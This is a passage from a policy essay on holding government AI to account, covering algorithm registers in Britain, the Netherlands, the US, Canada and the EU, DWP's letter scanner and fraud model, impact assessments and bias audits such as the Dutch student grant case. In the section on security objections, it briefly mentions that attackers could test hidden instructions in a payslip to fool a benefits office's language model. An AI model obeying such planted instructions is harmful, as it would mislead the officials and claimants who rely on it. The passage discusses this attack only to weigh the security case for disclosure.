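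Staff placed with the customer can learn things that logs don't record, such as why an official wants a list. OpenAI told Amnesty International that its embedded staff would provide oversight, and that it would work with the Defense Department to remedy any breach. But a few engineers cannot watch thousands of users, and they need the customer's goodwill to keep their clearances and access. They may also come to see the customer's problems as their own. If they do find a breach, secrecy rules could prevent them from telling anyone outside, so the public would have to trust that the company and the department had fixed it.

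Whistleblowers know what a programme is for. The reporting on Unit 8200 drew on people inside Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and revealed what the company's first review had missed. A developer can open a confidential channel to its own staff, to integrators' engineers and to the caseworkers and police officers who use the product, and can ask for a contract term that forbids the agency to punish anyone for using the channel. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, so the developer should treat a report as a reason to check its records and question the agency, not as grounds for suspension. On classified work, an employee who contacts the developer may be committing a crime, so the channel would have to lead to an inspector general or a legislative committee with clearance.

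The channel also has to reach someone who can act. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority continued despite a warning from one of its own lawyers.

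## Public registers of government algorithms

People outside an agency can raise concerns only about systems they know exist. An algorithm register is a public list in which government bodies describe the automated systems they use. Someone who loses a benefit after a check they do not understand could learn from the register that the agency ranks claims by risk, who built the model, and whether an official should have reviewed their file. Their lawyer could then ask for the claim's risk score, and a journalist could ask how often such scores are wrong.

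Britain's register uses a template called the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (UK government, 2023). According to its guidance, an agency puts one person in charge of collecting answers from its own teams and its suppliers. Writing the record takes about three to five hours once that person has the information. The first part is a short description for the general public, and the second is a longer one for readers such as journalists and campaigners. The agency's press office must approve the text, so a record is the agency's own account of its system.

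### A scanner for letters to a benefits department

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most British benefits, receives about 25,000 letters a day that are not on its own forms. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, a record published in November 2025, describes two tools that read them. One looks for signs that the writer may need urgent help, for example because of domestic abuse or thoughts of suicide. The other sorts letters by subject, such as a change of address.

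Software first turns each letter into text and removes personal details. A language model called BART then compares the letter with a set of labels. It treats each label as a statement, such as "this letter is about self-harm", and estimates how likely the letter is to imply it. Letters with signs of vulnerability go on a daily list for staff to check.

| Field | What DWP entered | What a reader still does not know |
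|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Accenture, whose staff did most of the development | What Accenture's staff can see; DWP only says that suppliers have clearance |
| Model | BART "by Facebook AI", in the version called bart-large-mnli | Very little, since the record links to the model itself |
| Scale | About 25,000 documents a day | How many letters the scanner flags |
| Human review | Staff assess each case | How soon anyone reads the letters it does not flag |
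| Performance | "Stable" across themes | Any accuracy figure |
| Appeals | Not applicable, because the tools do not affect payments | What to do if the scanner misses a letter |
| Risks | No key risk identified | Why missing a letter from a suicidal person is not one |
| Contact email | Not applicable | Whom to ask |

The record names every company in the chain. Accenture is the integrator, Amazon's cloud hosts the system, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, developed the model, BART. DWP's reply to a freedom of information request had said less, describing the model only as "pre-trained", and the blog post *DWP AI* asked by whom. Because anyone can download BART, Meta cannot see the letters and would not necessarily know that DWP uses its model. The register is one of the few places where Meta could find out.

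The missing accuracy figure matters more. DWP tested the scanner on at least 15 invented letters per theme, some public examples and two real letters with the personal details removed. Even if the scanner had recognised all 15 letters about suicide, it could plausibly miss up to 18% of such letters in real use. Staff reviewed the output every day after launch, but checking flagged letters reveals false alarms, not the letters the scanner missed. DWP also stated in the register that the models process no protected characteristics, which is odd for a tool that looks for mental illness, since British law can treat mental illness as a disability.

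#### A fraud model with 17 fields withheld

Less than three weeks later, DWP published a much emptier record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. It covers a model that looks for fraud when people ask for part of their first benefit payment early. DWP withheld 17 fields, including the model's name, the number of requests it scores and the data DWP trained it on.

Someone whose request DWP has refused can still learn from the record that a model may have picked them out, that an official made the decision, and that they can appeal or apply again. DWP also protects well against automation bias by mixing randomly chosen requests with the suspicious ones and not telling the official which is which.

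DWP's one measure of performance is that the model is about three times better at finding fraud than picking requests at random. If 5% of randomly picked requests were fraudulent, about 15% of flagged requests would be, and the other 85% would come from honest people. The record does not give the actual fraud rate among randomly picked requests, so readers cannot work out how many of the people flagged are honest.

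### Who has to file

| Register | Who must file | Main exemptions | Who checks | If an agency does not file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Government bodies, for high-risk systems | Lower-risk systems | The national audit office has measured coverage | Auditors and members of parliament can criticise it |
| UK | Central government departments and agencies that deal with the public | Anything exempt under freedom of information law | The agency approves its own record; a central team advises | The policy sets no penalty |
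| US | Federal agencies, every year | Limited exceptions; agencies report common commercial tools together | The White House budget office collects the lists | The 2025 lists came out months late |
| Canada | Federal departments, before they use a system to help decide about people | National security systems | The department, with outside reviewers for higher-impact systems | The Treasury Board can apply its general compliance rules |
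| EU, from December 2027 | Suppliers of high-risk systems and the public bodies that use them | Police and migration systems go in a non-public section | National regulators | Regulators can fine suppliers; public bodies may not use an unregistered system |

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires departments to file a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions about members of the public, even if the tool only scores or sorts cases. The requirement applies from the pilot stage onwards. The government encourages police forces and local councils to file records but does not require them to. In 2024, the register held two records from policing, according to the British technology ministry's (DSIT's) *Response* to an information request.

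In Canada, a department instead publishes the impact assessment it had to carry out before using the system. Readers can see what the tool is for and how the department answered questions about possible harm.

The EU database is the only one of the five backed by fines, but it has been delayed. Registration depends on the rules for high-risk systems in sensitive fields, which now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* confirms that this date covers law enforcement and border management. Entries for systems that score benefit claimants will be public, but suppliers and authorities will register systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control in a secure section that only the European Commission and national regulators can read.

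### How much the registers contain

The Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations what AI they used or had used (*AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*, 2024). They listed 433 systems, of which 5%, or about 22, were in the Dutch register. Many of the others were experiments, and only 120 systems were in regular use, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). But even if all the registered systems were in regular use, the register would have contained only about 18% of the AI in regular use.

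In a written reply to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, the Dutch government pointed out that agencies do not have to register every AI system. That is fair if agencies classify their systems honestly. But the Court of Audit found that they have an incentive to call a system low-risk, and that they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of their systems. The court's count of AI systems also left out military and intelligence systems and ChatGPT that staff used on their own initiative, according to NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems; risks often unclear* (2024).

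British departments were slow to register their algorithms. Eleven months after the government made registration compulsory, the register held 33 records, and the Public Accounts Committee warned in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that slow progress was putting public trust at risk. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible, explained in Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* that getting teams to agree in a meeting did not make them submit their records, so her team had to go out and help them. The total reached 59 in May 2025, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), though a minister's answer to Parliament that November (Murray, *Public Sector*, 2025) still gave the number as "over 36". The register held 125 records by spring 2026, according to *Designing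 transparency for government AI*, and in August Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* counted 136 from 73 public bodies.

Nobody knows what share of British government AI this represents. A minister told Parliament in 2026 that no single mechanism counts every tool in use (Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments*). The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for every tool they had identified by that March, which it calls a "full picture" of central government services.

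At least two important Home Office tools were missing from the register in June 2026, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from Open Rights Group, a digital rights group that wants both suspended. Both tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o. One summarises asylum interviews, and the other answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in applicants' countries. Applicants are not told about the tools and cannot correct the summaries. In the pilot, 9% of the summaries were too flawed to use. Under the government's own policy, departments must register tools such as a language model that summarises text from the public for officials who will make decisions based on it, which seems to cover the interview tool.

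US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* puts the earlier figure at about 2,133, which would make the increase 69% instead of 105%. Better reporting probably explains part of the increase. NASA went from about 18 uses to 425, more than a fifth of the total increase. About half of the listed uses, 1,818, were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

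The American list should be most useful for "high-impact" uses, which need the safeguards that the White House budget office (OMB) set out in April 2025. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report any waivers. But FedScoop found that agencies varied substantially in which uses they disclosed as high-impact. As with the Dutch register, each agency classifies its own uses and would have to do the extra work that the label requires. A count of high-impact uses would therefore partly measure how willing each agency was to use the label.

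### Whether anyone uses them

Journalists and researchers read registers. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) used a newly published record to report that DWP was using software to scan benefit claimants' online messages for signs of danger. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* drew on the American inventory and called for better ones. Much of what outsiders know about the tool that summarises tips for American immigration agents also comes from an inventory, but its entry did not name the model's developer.

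The clearest evidence that a register can force an agency to answer comes from a dispute over a record DWP had not yet published. In January 2025 someone asked DWP which AI tools it planned to register. DWP refused to say, replying that it would eventually publish the information when it chose to. The ICO enforces British freedom of information law as well as data protection law, and its *Decision notice* (2025) ordered DWP to hand over the list within 30 days. Some of the tools were already in use or close to it, and the ICO did not accept that the public should wait indefinitely to learn their names. DWP had a list to hand over only because the register required it to identify its tools. But DWP risked a finding of contempt of court if it disobeyed the order, and that risk came from freedom of information law, not the register's own rules.

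Without a register, each person usually has to file their own request for information. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, a University of Edinburgh study of requests about automated welfare, found that people who accepted the Department for Work and Pensions' standard refusals obtained less information than those who complained to the Information Commissioner's Office. A register gives the same information to people who lack the time or knowledge to pursue a complaint.

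None of these examples shows an agency correcting a decision because of a register entry, and such corrections would be hard to trace. A claimant would have to know that a particular tool had handled their case, but a register lists tools without identifying the people they were used on. The people best placed to investigate for claimants also have limited capacity. According to the *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024), Dutch councillors doubt their own knowledge of AI, and only a few local audit bodies examine AI systems, sporadically. The Government Digital Service evaluated how British records affected public trust in March 2026, but its progress report does not give the result.

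### Making registration a condition of access

A developer could refuse to let an agency use its model for adverse decisions until the agency has published a record. The agency would send a link, and the developer would check that the record names the model and describes the use the agency had told it about. The agency would have to update the record before using the model for anything else. The EU's AI Act will similarly bar a public body from using a high-risk system that it finds is missing from the EU database.

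This condition is easier to defend than most limits a company might put on a government. In Britain it would only require a department to follow a rule the government has already made, and the UK government writes that companies selling algorithms to public bodies "should be comfortable with this level of transparency". It would also add a penalty, which the British policy lacks. Complying would take a few hours of an official's time, which is little for a system that handles thousands of claims.

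Requiring a government to publish a register record could fail for the Home Office's asylum tools. The department reaches OpenAI's model through Microsoft's cloud, according to Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), so Microsoft would have to include the requirement in its own contracts and check that it is met. The developer should also ask for the record before caseworkers use the tool on real cases, because cutting them off once they depend on it would lengthen the asylum queue.

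An agency could also satisfy the condition with a record full of "N/A", so the developer would need to insist on a few fields: the model and version, the integrator, the number of people affected, what happens to people the system flags, the system's error rates, and an address for complaints. DWP's record on its letter scanner gives no error rates or address for complaints. Agencies with no official register, such as most police forces, could publish the same information on their own websites.

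### A list from the developer

Alternatively, a developer could publish its own list of government customers and what each uses the model for. This would help most with the police, because the British Home Office holds no central record of police forces' AI contracts or suppliers, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *National Crime Agency and Police*. A police force also could not edit the developer's list, whereas Leicestershire Police removed details of a contract with Palantir from the public record after the campaign group Good Law Project asked about it, according to the group's *UK police forces dodge questions on Palantir*.

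Two separate lists would also allow an estimate of how many systems are on neither. Suppose an official register contains 60 tools built on language models, developers' own lists contain 50, and 30 tools appear on both. The total is then roughly

A × B / C

where A and B are the lengths of the two lists and C is the overlap, so 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The lists name 80 different tools between them, which leaves about 20 that nobody has disclosed. The method assumes that being on one list does not make a tool more likely to be on the other. In practice a secretive agency would try to stay off both, so the true number would probably be higher. It would still be better than having no estimate at all, which is Britain's position now.

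To include agencies that buy through a cloud company or an integrator, the developer would have to require those firms to report their government customers. It would also have to refuse confidentiality clauses that forbid naming the customer. For classified work, it could publish totals.

### Security, trade secrets and fraudsters

One objection to registers is that a record helps attackers, and language models have made this more serious. Someone who knows which model a benefits office uses can test at home which hidden instructions in a payslip will fool it. But there are only a few leading models, so an attacker could try them all without the record. The UK government calls obscurity "a weak cyber security defence" and says that if publishing this much information would endanger a system, the system probably has faults that need fixing anyway. An agency could reasonably keep its exact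 prompts out of the public record and show them to an auditor. If even a tool's existence is secret, British policy allows the agency to publish nothing, though the government expects such cases to be rare.

Suppliers may also object that a record reveals trade secrets. The British template asks for general descriptions, similar to those developers already publish about their models, and naming Accenture in the letter scanner's record reveals little to its competitors. According to Murray, suppliers must give departments enough information to complete a record, with some exemptions for commercially sensitive details. A developer can avoid most of this problem by stating in the contract that the agency may name the developer and its model.

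The strongest objection is about fraud, since people who know that a model looks for recently opened bank accounts will use old ones. But agencies tend to apply this objection too broadly. The SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* describes a case in which the British tax authority refused to confirm whether it held information about its use of generative AI, after taxpayers had become suspicious of letters with American spellings. The tribunal found that the harm the authority feared was speculative and ordered it to answer.

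DWP did better in March 2026, when a tribunal dismissed an appeal for full copies of its data protection assessments for fraud detection. But DWP offered little evidence about how fraudsters work. It described two gangs, one of which had falsely claimed £53.9 million. According to the First-tier Tribunal's *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), nothing suggested that either gang had used knowledge of how DWP processes data. One used stolen identities. The other sent in claims with forged documents and, when DWP rejected one, kept trying until it got through, a method that can reveal what a system checks even to someone who has read nothing about it.

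An agency can publish almost everything about a model except its inputs and the score that triggers a check. In its record on benefit advances, DWP withholds how many requests the model scores and how the department stores its data, though neither would help anyone pass the check. Publishing the number of people flagged and the share of them who turned out to be honest would not help a fraudster either, and a claimant's lawyer would want those figures first.

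## Impact assessments and audits

Agencies write their own register entries, and readers usually cannot check whether a system works as the agency claims. Impact assessments and audits can provide more information. An agency does an impact assessment before it deploys a system, to predict whom the system could harm and plan how to prevent that. An auditor examines a system in use against stated criteria and can count the people it has wrongly flagged.

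Impact assessments and audits can be internal or independent. An agency's own staff can open any file, but they work for the people whose project they are judging. Outsiders are freer to publish bad results but must be given access. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, spent 18 months examining how the cost-cutting team DOGE had handled agencies' data. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that four agencies gave the GAO incomplete information and two did not engage with it, so the GAO could not be sure the data had been protected.

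### Canada's questionnaire

A Canadian federal department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using software to make or support decisions about people. The rule applies even if an official makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the assessment as a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 77. The risk questions cover such things as whether the decision can be reversed and what data the system uses.

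The score, as a percentage of 169, puts the system at one of four levels. The duties below come from the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* and from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The system may decide | No special approval |
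| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person must decide | The department's most senior official |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two independent reports | A person must decide | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The tool deducts 15% from a system's risk score if the department earns at least 80% of the points for precautions, such as consultations and audit trails. A system that scores 90 risk points, or 53%, is at level III, where a person must make each final decision. If the department earns 62 points for precautions, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system moves to level II, where it may make decisions without a person. A department can therefore avoid the requirement for a human decision by documenting other precautions, but only if the system's score before the deduction is between 51%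 and about 59%.

Officials who do not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This rule is strict on questions about precautions, because the department gets no credit for a precaution it cannot confirm, but lenient on questions about risk. A department that knows nothing about a language model's training data could get a lower risk score than one that knows the data is poor. Better documentation from the developer could therefore raise a department's risk score, which gives the department a reason not to ask for it.

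The department completes the questionnaire when design begins and again before launch, then publishes the final version. The expert reviewers check the answers and the evidence behind them. They should have access to the model "where possible", and the department must publish their report or a summary before launch. But the department chooses the reviewers and may pay them. The guide treats payment as a possible conflict of interest and warns against two departments reviewing each other's systems.

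Canada also reserves the right to test a supplier's proprietary software and to let outsiders audit it. Under the 2023 directive, the supplier must deliver every released version to the department for safekeeping. A developer that sells only remote access to a model would have trouble meeting that condition.

### The EU's fundamental rights assessment

From December 2027, a European city that buys a high-risk tool to assess welfare claims will have to assess its effect on people's rights before first using it. The European Commission's *Article 27*, the official text of this part of the AI Act, lists six things the city must describe:

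- the process in which it will use the tool;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the tool is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those groups;
- how people will oversee the tool;
- what the city will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The city sends the results to the national regulator and updates them if something changes. It does not calculate a score, and Article 27 does not require an outside reviewer. In similar cases the city may rely on an assessment the supplier has already made. The supplier may know the system's weaknesses better than the city does, but it cannot know how many caseworkers the city will assign to review refusals.

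EDRi welcomed the fact that the 2026 amendment to the Act kept these assessments, but its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) warns that cities may reuse their data protection assessments as a shortcut and overlook other rights. Robodebt shows why that matters, because even if the agency had handled tax records securely, it would still have demanded money from people who owed nothing.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems on the market before 2 December 2027 come under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies them, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unmodified. A benefits tool sold in November 2027 might therefore operate for almost three years without this assessment.

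### The American deadline

M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget's 2025 memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, gave US agencies 365 days to put safeguards around "high-impact" AI or stop using it. The impact assessment must cover the system's purpose, data, costs and effects on civil rights, and set dates for reassessment. A reviewer who did not work on the system, but who works for the same agency, comments on the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. Intelligence agencies are exempt, as are small, temporary pilots.

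Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet AI risk management requirements. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, but some did not reply (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the compliance entries for 90 high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The State Department retired one high-impact use. NASA said its only high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review.

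Other agencies decided that some of their tools were no longer high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system, and the Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft office assistants. These changes may well be right, since neither kind of tool normally decides anything about a person. More worrying, five departments had published no update, including Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security, whose agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from photographs.

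An agency can also avoid the rules by arguing that AI is not the "principal basis" for a decision. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) criticises Homeland Security for avoiding the high-risk label on the grounds that a person reviews the output. Under M-25-21, AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but the agency decides whether it is. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026) reports that in August the federal personnel office likewise advised that AI which helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category.

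In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security adopted a new AI policy that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, even the ban on improper large-scale surveillance, if the waiver is consistent with the law and government-wide policy. In *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026), Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a waiver needs no independent review, notice to Congress or end date. A month later, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concluded that the department had failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards of transparency.

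### Nine Dutch algorithms

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms in use, chosen for their risk and their effect on the public. The auditors applied a list of basic requirements that the court had developed with government bodies the year before. They checked who was responsible for each system, whether anyone tested it for bias, and who could access its data. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports that three passed, including one that decides whether people are medically fit to drive.

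Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The police did not check their crime forecasting system for bias. The office responsible for identity data had outsourced an algorithm that judges the quality of passport photographs. It could not verify the judgements itself, so it would not know if the software rejected photographs of darker-skinned people more often.

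The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) calls the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed at odds with the responsible minister's promise to work with the audited organisations on the faults. The auditors could obtain and publish the facts, but fixing the systems was up to the bodies that ran them.

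### The Dutch student grant checks

Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant. From 2012 to 2023 the student finance agency, DUO, chose whose address to check using simple rules that gave a higher risk score to younger students, vocational students and those who lived close to their parents. Staff then made their own selection and considered fraud less likely in student houses, where students with a migration background were less likely to live, according to NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024).

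When journalists exposed the pattern in June 2023, nobody had evaluated the checks for years. The minister stopped the risk profiling at once and hired the consultancy PwC to investigate. PwC confirmed indirect discrimination, but it had no data on students' backgrounds and worked from surnames and estimates. The national statistics office then gave this data to the foundation Algorithm Audit. The rules had been twice as likely to label students high-risk if they had a non-European migration background, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024).

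*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), which covers more than 250,000 students, also tests a method for auditors who cannot get data on ethnicity. Software groups students by similarities in the data the agency holds, then looks for groups that the algorithm treats unusually. The method pointed to the known disparity, but a person still has to work out who is in a flagged group and whether the difference in treatment is justified.

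The audits had consequences. In October 2024 a court refused to let DUO use its evidence against a student because the selection had been discriminatory, according to the Dutch Ministry of Education's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*. The government then decided to refund every fine and reclaimed grant, and set aside €61 million, according to Computable. The refunds must also cover students who really had cheated. In 2026 the government added compensation of up to €2,000 per student and set aside another €80 million, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students discriminated against by DUO to receive compensation*. After abandoning the risk profile, DUO was to check students at random.

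### Rotterdam, Sweden and Britain

In Rotterdam, the local audit office warned in 2021 that the city's welfare fraud model might be using gender and area of residence, according to Compact. The city suspended the model that year. Lighthouse Reports, working with the magazine WIRED, later obtained the trained model and enough information about its training data to run it. The model used 315 facts about each person. The journalists invented welfare recipients and changed one characteristic at a time to see how the score changed. Being a woman, being young, having children and speaking poor Dutch all tended to raise it. The city had already stopped using the model, so the reconstruction could only explain past harm.

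Sweden's social insurance agency refused to give Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet its model, which flagged parents claiming benefits for time off with a sick child. They instead got data from an official inspectorate on more than 6,000 people investigated in 2017, some of whom the agency had picked at random. In 2024 they reported that the model wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes more often than others. They could show whom the model singled out, but not which inputs caused this. The Swedish data protection authority opened an inquiry, and the agency stopped using the model in 2025.

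Britain's DWP had full access when it tested its own model for benefit advances, the one whose register record has 17 blank fields. The internal analysis, dated February 2024, found significant differences in results by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but did not cover race or sex. DWP released a redacted version only after a freedom of information request. It kept using the model on the grounds that officials make the final decisions, so this examination led to the least change of the three despite having the best access.

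### Comparing honest people in two groups

An auditor can check for bias by comparing how often the system flags honest people in each group. Suppose two groups each contain 10,000 claimants, and 2% cheat in group A and 6% in group B. In both groups, the system catches 80% of cheats and wrongly flags 10% of honest people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats | 200 | 600 |
| Cheats flagged | 160 | 480 |
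| Honest people | 9,800 | 9,400 |
| Honest people flagged | 980 | 940 |
| Share of honest people flagged | 10% | 10% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 14% | 34% |

An honest person is equally likely to be flagged in either group, but a flag on someone in group A is much more likely to be a mistake. To make the flags equally accurate without catching fewer cheats, the agency would have to cut wrongful flags in group A to 3.2% of honest people. Honest people in group B would then be three times as likely as those in group A to face an investigation. Amsterdam faced this choice with Smart Check. The agency has to make the choice itself, but an auditor should report both rows, since a supplier could advertise whichever one looks better.

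The fraud rates themselves may be wrong. If inspectors have always investigated group B more closely, they will have found more fraud there. Investigating a random sample of claimants avoids this, but reliably detecting a difference between 10% and 13% would require roughly 1,800 honest people from each group. Auditors also need to know which group each person belongs to. Orrick notes that the 2026 EU amendment widens the legal basis for using sensitive data in such tests when strictly necessary, but does not require anyone to run them.

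### Auditing a language model

The journalists could run Rotterdam's model on their own computers and change any of its 315 inputs. An auditor of a benefits office that uses a commercial language model usually cannot get a copy of the model. During the audit, the developer may also replace the model, or the integrator may change its instructions. An audit result therefore applies only to the model version, instructions, settings and retrieved documents that were tested.

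Under M-25-21, an agency without access to a model can query it and observe the answers, or send test data to the vendor and get the results back. Querying the model is better because a vendor that runs the test can see the questions and choose the settings.

Auditors can learn a lot from queries alone. Suppose they write 1,000 fictional claims in two versions that differ only in the claimant's name, one typically Dutch and one typically Moroccan. The model gives both versions the same recommendation in 970 cases. In the other 30, it treats the claimant with the Moroccan name worse 22 times and the one with the Dutch name worse eight times. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about once in 60 such tests. The auditors should also submit identical files twice, because language models can give different answers to the same question. Comparing names would detect a reaction to the names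 themselves, but it could miss bias based on addresses or writing style.

#### What the developer can supply

A developer can help most by keeping a fixed version of the model available. Many developers already sell dated versions, but they eventually retire them. Canada's guide suggests allowing one to three months for an expert review, so a developer that gives two weeks' notice of a replacement doesn't leave enough time to repeat the review. GSA's contract clause requires suppliers to report certain harmful changes within seven days, but an agency needs notice beforehand so it can test the new version.

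Auditors also need test access to the model, with the same settings the agency uses and at a price a small audit office can afford. The developer should not suspend their accounts for submitting offensive or fraudulent test files, or require its approval before they publish the results. The integrator has to supply the instructions and the retrieval software, which the developer may never have seen.

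Article 53 of the EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested their models. They must give this documentation to regulators on request, explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open-source models must publish the summary but are exempt from these other duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. Article 53 gives no right to the documents to an agency that buys a finished product from an integrator, or to the agency's auditor. The developer could share them anyway, with trade secrets removed, and add its test results for the languages that claimants use.

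### Whether audits legitimise bad systems

Critics argue that audits can make a harmful system look respectable. An auditor who checked only whether Robodebt's software divided annual income correctly would have passed it. An agency can choose narrow criteria, publish the favourable results and claim to have settled whether it should score people at all. Britain's analysis supports this criticism, since the Department for Work and Pensions found disparities and cited human review as a reason to continue.

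The Dutch student case is the best reply to the critics. Without figures on who was flagged, DUO could have kept calling its rules neutral, and the students would have had a much weaker case for refunds. Refusing to audit would not have stopped the checks, which had already run for a decade without an evaluation. The critics are right about the criteria, though. Auditors should check whether the law allows the practice and whether a less intrusive method would work, and the agency should state beforehand which results would make it stop.

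Switching off an algorithm also has drawbacks. When the Dutch Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit. An agency that has no manual process ready when the audit begins will have a strong reason to explain away a bad result.
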